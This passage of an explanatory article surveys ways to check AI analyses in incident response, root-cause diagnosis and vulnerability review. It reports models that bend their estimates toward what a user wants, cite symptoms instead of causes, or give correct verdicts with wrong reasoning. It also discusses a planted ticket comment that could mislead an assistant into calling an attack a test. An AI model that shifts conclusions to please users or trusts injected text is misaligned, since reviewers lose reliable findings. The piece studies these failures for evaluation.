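| Someone with authority approved a test | E5 | Its author is unknown, and it is instruction text |
| The test covered this account and computer | None | Nobody has checked |
| The tester was the person who signed in | None | E1 identifies an account, not a person |
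| The activity was harmless | None | E2 points to an attack |

The obvious alternative explanation is that an attacker used a stolen password. This explains E1 and E2, and it would also explain E5, because an attacker with access to the ticket system has a reason to leave such a comment. This explanation fits the evidence better, although it isn't proven. The table also shows the next step, which is to ask the security team whether it ran a test on this account.

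Software can do some of this work. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a judge that rejects an answer when its final label contradicts its written reasoning. This judge would catch a report that described E2 as a sign of attack and then called the event harmless. However, the paper acknowledges that wrong but consistent reasoning passes, so someone still has to compare the premises with the evidence.

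Asking a model whether the file supports a given verdict can produce a misleading answer. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) investigates why a model misdiagnosed computer faults by giving a second model the correct answer and having it reconstruct a path to that answer from the records. The paper warns that a model given the answer can build a chain of evidence that the records alone would not single out. It could presumably do the same for a wrong verdict. A safer method is to ask for the best case for each competing verdict in separate sessions, with the same evidence, and then compare the cases.

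### Evidence recall and evidence precision

If someone has already established which items matter to a question, two shares measure how well an analysis covered them:

evidence recall = (relevant items that the system used) / (all relevant items)

evidence precision = (relevant items that the system used) / (all items that the system used)

Suppose experienced analysts, before seeing the sign-in report, agree on four relevant items: E1, E2, E3 and the company's list of approved tests, which nobody gave the assistant. The report cites E1 to E5, so it cites three of the four relevant items and two others. Its evidence recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and its evidence precision is 3/5, or 0.60. If it had never cited E2, recall would fall to 2/4, or 0.50.

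Evidence recall counts items of evidence, whereas citation recall counts claims. An evaluator also has to decide whether using an item means citing it, which readers can see, or just opening it, which software can log. Under either rule, the sign-in report gets credit for E2 even though its verdict contradicts E2.

### A correct diagnosis with the wrong evidence

The easiest way to get a reliable reference answer is to cause the problem deliberately. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) did this in *TriFleetRCA*, on a small live system that used Kubernetes, software for managing applications across several machines. They created four faults: a program with too little memory, a missing software image, a service that was switched off, and a network rule that blocked all outgoing traffic. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters received up to 25 lines of logs and system records, named a cause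 and listed the lines that supported it. They ran each fault five times in each of five set-ups, producing 100 analyses.

Three of the set-ups differed in how widely the software searched for evidence. These are the results for the blocked network:

| Records searched | Correct cause named | Right evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One application's area | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
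| The whole system | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Across all five set-ups, the model cited the right evidence in none of the 25 analyses of the blocked-network fault, but in every analysis of the other three faults. It cited the application's error message and other symptoms instead of the network rule. An engineer following those citations would inspect the failed application and could miss the rule that caused the failure.

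Patel and colleagues conclude that the model "reasons from the cause and cites the symptom". Results were better with a wider search, which fits this explanation because the rule was then more likely to be in the prompt. But they didn't remove the rule and run the model again, so the model may sometimes have guessed the cause from the errors. The scoring also relied on text patterns. They revised these patterns after seeing the answers, which changed the scores of 19 analyses.

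An earlier version of the system often didn't collect the record of why a program had stopped. When a program ran out of memory, the model reported only that the program kept crashing, with a confidence of 0.8. The available evidence supported that answer, so a check limited to the file would have passed it. A reviewer needs to ask which record would settle the question and whether the system collected it. The model's confidence doesn't help, because Patel and colleagues found that it was high with or without the decisive line.

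### Correct answers with too little evidence

Comparing a diagnosis with the right answer can hide this kind of failure. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in cloud systems, points out that scoring a diagnosis by how similar its wording is to the right answer can hide partial errors. When a fault spreads through several components, the path it took matters as well as where it started.

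*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) scores the path separately. It tests AI agents on faults in company databases, where one table feeds another. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates is a day out of date. The wrong rates pass into the payments table, then the revenue table, then the dashboard. Because the researchers inserted the fault, their software can work out both the cause and the items that establish it, which here are the three tables.

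The software then compares this list with the items the agent opened. A correct answer with an evidence recall below 0.5 counts as a "lucky guess". In the example, one agent opens all three tables and scores 1.0. Another names the same cause after reading only the dashboard figure and a log. Kwok and colleagues give this second agent a recall of 1/3, but neither item is on the list, so the right score would seem to be 0. Both scores are below 0.5, so the answer counts as a lucky guess either way.

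The main test gave each of seven commercial models 64 tasks twice, for 896 attempts in total:

| Model | Correct cause | Correct, with recall of at least 0.5 | Lucky guesses among correct answers | Average evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% | 0.80 |
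| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% | 0.84 |

On average, the models found the correct cause 48% of the time, and 18% of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Better models found more causes, but the share of lucky guesses didn't fall much. The last column shows that opening the right items isn't enough, since Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the highest recall scores but was wrong four times out of five.

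The label "lucky guess" is sometimes too harsh. All 75 lucky guesses came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message, and none were among the 105 correct answers to tasks where the only symptom was a wrong figure. An error message can include the name of the faulty column, so an agent that reads it has some evidence for its answer even if it never traces the fault. When Kwok and colleagues made the problem description vaguer, both correct answers and lucky guesses became less common, which suggests that the wording gave agents a shortcut.

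The method accepts only one list of evidence per task. In seven of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single direct route to the cause could fall below the threshold. The score records which items the agent opened, not whether they affected the answer.

The measure can still help improve a system. Kwok and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for covering the evidence behind correct answers. On about 500 held-out attempts, the share of correct answers with enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. This was expected because the training rewarded evidence coverage, but accuracy also rose, from 29.2% to 36.7%. Training the model only to imitate the listed evidence paths made both results worse.

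### Correct verdicts with the wrong explanation

An analysis can also examine the right material but misunderstand it. Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 known software vulnerabilities, using the code from before and after each repair. The models had to decide whether the code was vulnerable and explain why. Testing each model on all 228 pieces of code with two prompts produced 4,560 answers. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with a root cause that human experts had verified.

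Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt specified the type of vulnerability to look for. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to the wrong line and described the flawed line as good practice. A developer who trusted this report would probably change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

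Human reviewers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements. They disagreed with 9% of its judgements that an explanation was wrong and 1.5% of its judgements that one was right. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the true share of wrong explanations is about 29%, so GPT-5's mistakes barely affect the main result.

A larger uncertainty is what the figure includes. Each prompt covered 1,140 answers about vulnerable code, but more than 1,140 verdicts were correct, so some must have been correct verdicts that repaired code was safe. A wrong explanation is harder to define for repaired code, because the flaw is gone.

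Looking at both versions of the code together is a stricter test. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 correctly explained both the flaw and its repair in fewer than 30% of pairs. Newer models may do better.

Lu and colleagues also took 100 small test programs and changed details that had no bearing on the answer, renaming variables and adding code that never runs. With the basic prompt, a combined score for correct verdicts and explanations fell by an average of 26.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69 to 23. The flaw was the same in both versions, so the drop suggests that the models had relied partly on how the code looked.

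### Changing only the framing

The wording of a request can also change a conclusion when the evidence stays the same. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to reach correct conclusions, from integrity, which means letting only the evidence determine the conclusion. This definition of integrity is close to analysis integrity, but the paper's experiment tests only one threat to it, a user's stated wish for a particular result.

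The simulated data covered prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The mergers eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, for an average of about 4.2%. Fourteen models analysed the data by running code. One prompt asked them to determine the effect, another said the user wanted to show that prices rose, and a third said the user wanted to show that prices did not rise. Most models had 30 runs per prompt. A second version of the data described shops instead of hospitals, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

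The experiment measured accuracy with the neutral prompt and compared those estimates with the ones from the "did not rise" prompt:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model estimates a 4% rise with the neutral prompt and 1% under pressure, its shift is 0.75. The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often shifted most, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The version with shops showed the same overall pattern.

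Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant could adapt its presentation to the user's purpose but should not change the estimate. They are replying to the objection that these models were only following instructions, since the user had asked for a particular result. Their reply seems right for an analysis that other people will rely on.

The evidence that better models have less integrity is weaker than the evidence that models shift their estimates under pressure. Accurate estimates in this test are small, and the shift is measured as a proportion of the estimate. A drop of two percentage points is half of a 4% estimate but a tenth of a 20% estimate, so the formula can make an accurate model look less stable than an inaccurate one. Allen and Peterson also scored methods and results on a nine-point scale, and the best models lost the most points under pressure, but models with higher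 scores have more points to lose.

Allen and Peterson suggest running the same analysis with several framings as a check. For the sign-in report, someone could ask the assistant to determine what happened, then to show that the event was a test, and then to show that it was an attack. If the verdict changes to match the request, the evidence isn't determining it. A stable verdict is less informative, because the ticket comment is in the file for all three runs and could mislead the assistant in each.

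### When nobody knows the right answer

The framing test is useful for real investigations because it needs no reference answer. A reviewer can also list premises, search for contrary evidence and compare rival conclusions without knowing the truth. Evidence recall is harder to use because someone has to decide which items matter, and experts may disagree about this or all overlook the same record. Allen and Peterson cite a 2018 study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data, and their estimates ranged from a slight negative effect to nearly a threefold increase in the odds. Expert agreement is useful evidence, but it can't replace a known cause.

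*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) shows that research is far from checking whole investigations. Open-source intelligence is drawn from publicly available material. The paper reviews 74 studies, 48 of them in detail. Fourteen of the 74 deal mainly with collecting material and 12 with analysing it, compared with six on verification and four on human review. None proposes a complete verification process that combines checking facts across sources, tracking provenance and detecting planted material.

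Only one of the 48 measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system made up statements or failed to support them. The rate was 4%, and citation accuracy was 96%. The system used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a carefully chosen set of documents that is private, so other researchers can't reproduce the test. Palmieri and colleagues add that accurate citations don't guarantee that the system selected or weighed the evidence well.

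The review's verdict on current systems is somewhat too harsh. It reports that no model performed adequately in *CyberThreat-Eval*, a test based on the daily work of threat analysts. But *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) itself concludes that models can save analysts a lot of work, though they still struggle to reach expert level at some tasks, such as choosing which reports deserve attention and identifying attackers' techniques. The review also covers studies chosen by expert judgement instead of a fully repeatable search, so its counts describe its own collection better than the whole field.

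The advice to treat AI-generated intelligence as a draft is still sensible, but sending the draft to a person doesn't by itself verify it. None of the AI-agent studies in the review tested whether human oversight worked. In one experiment, ten professional threat hunters judged fabricated threat reports to be true about as often as real ones. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to give reviewers the underlying records and a list of premises to check, along with the finished report.

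An organisation can measure how well its review process works by staging cases with known answers, much as Patel and colleagues did with faults. It could carry out several sign-ins, approve only some of them as tests, and leave misleading comments in the tickets. It would then know which verdicts were right, which records should have settled each case, and how many errors the reviewers caught. Staged cases are likely to be simpler than real attacks, and people may behave differently if they expect them, so a good result would not guarantee the same performance in a real investigation.
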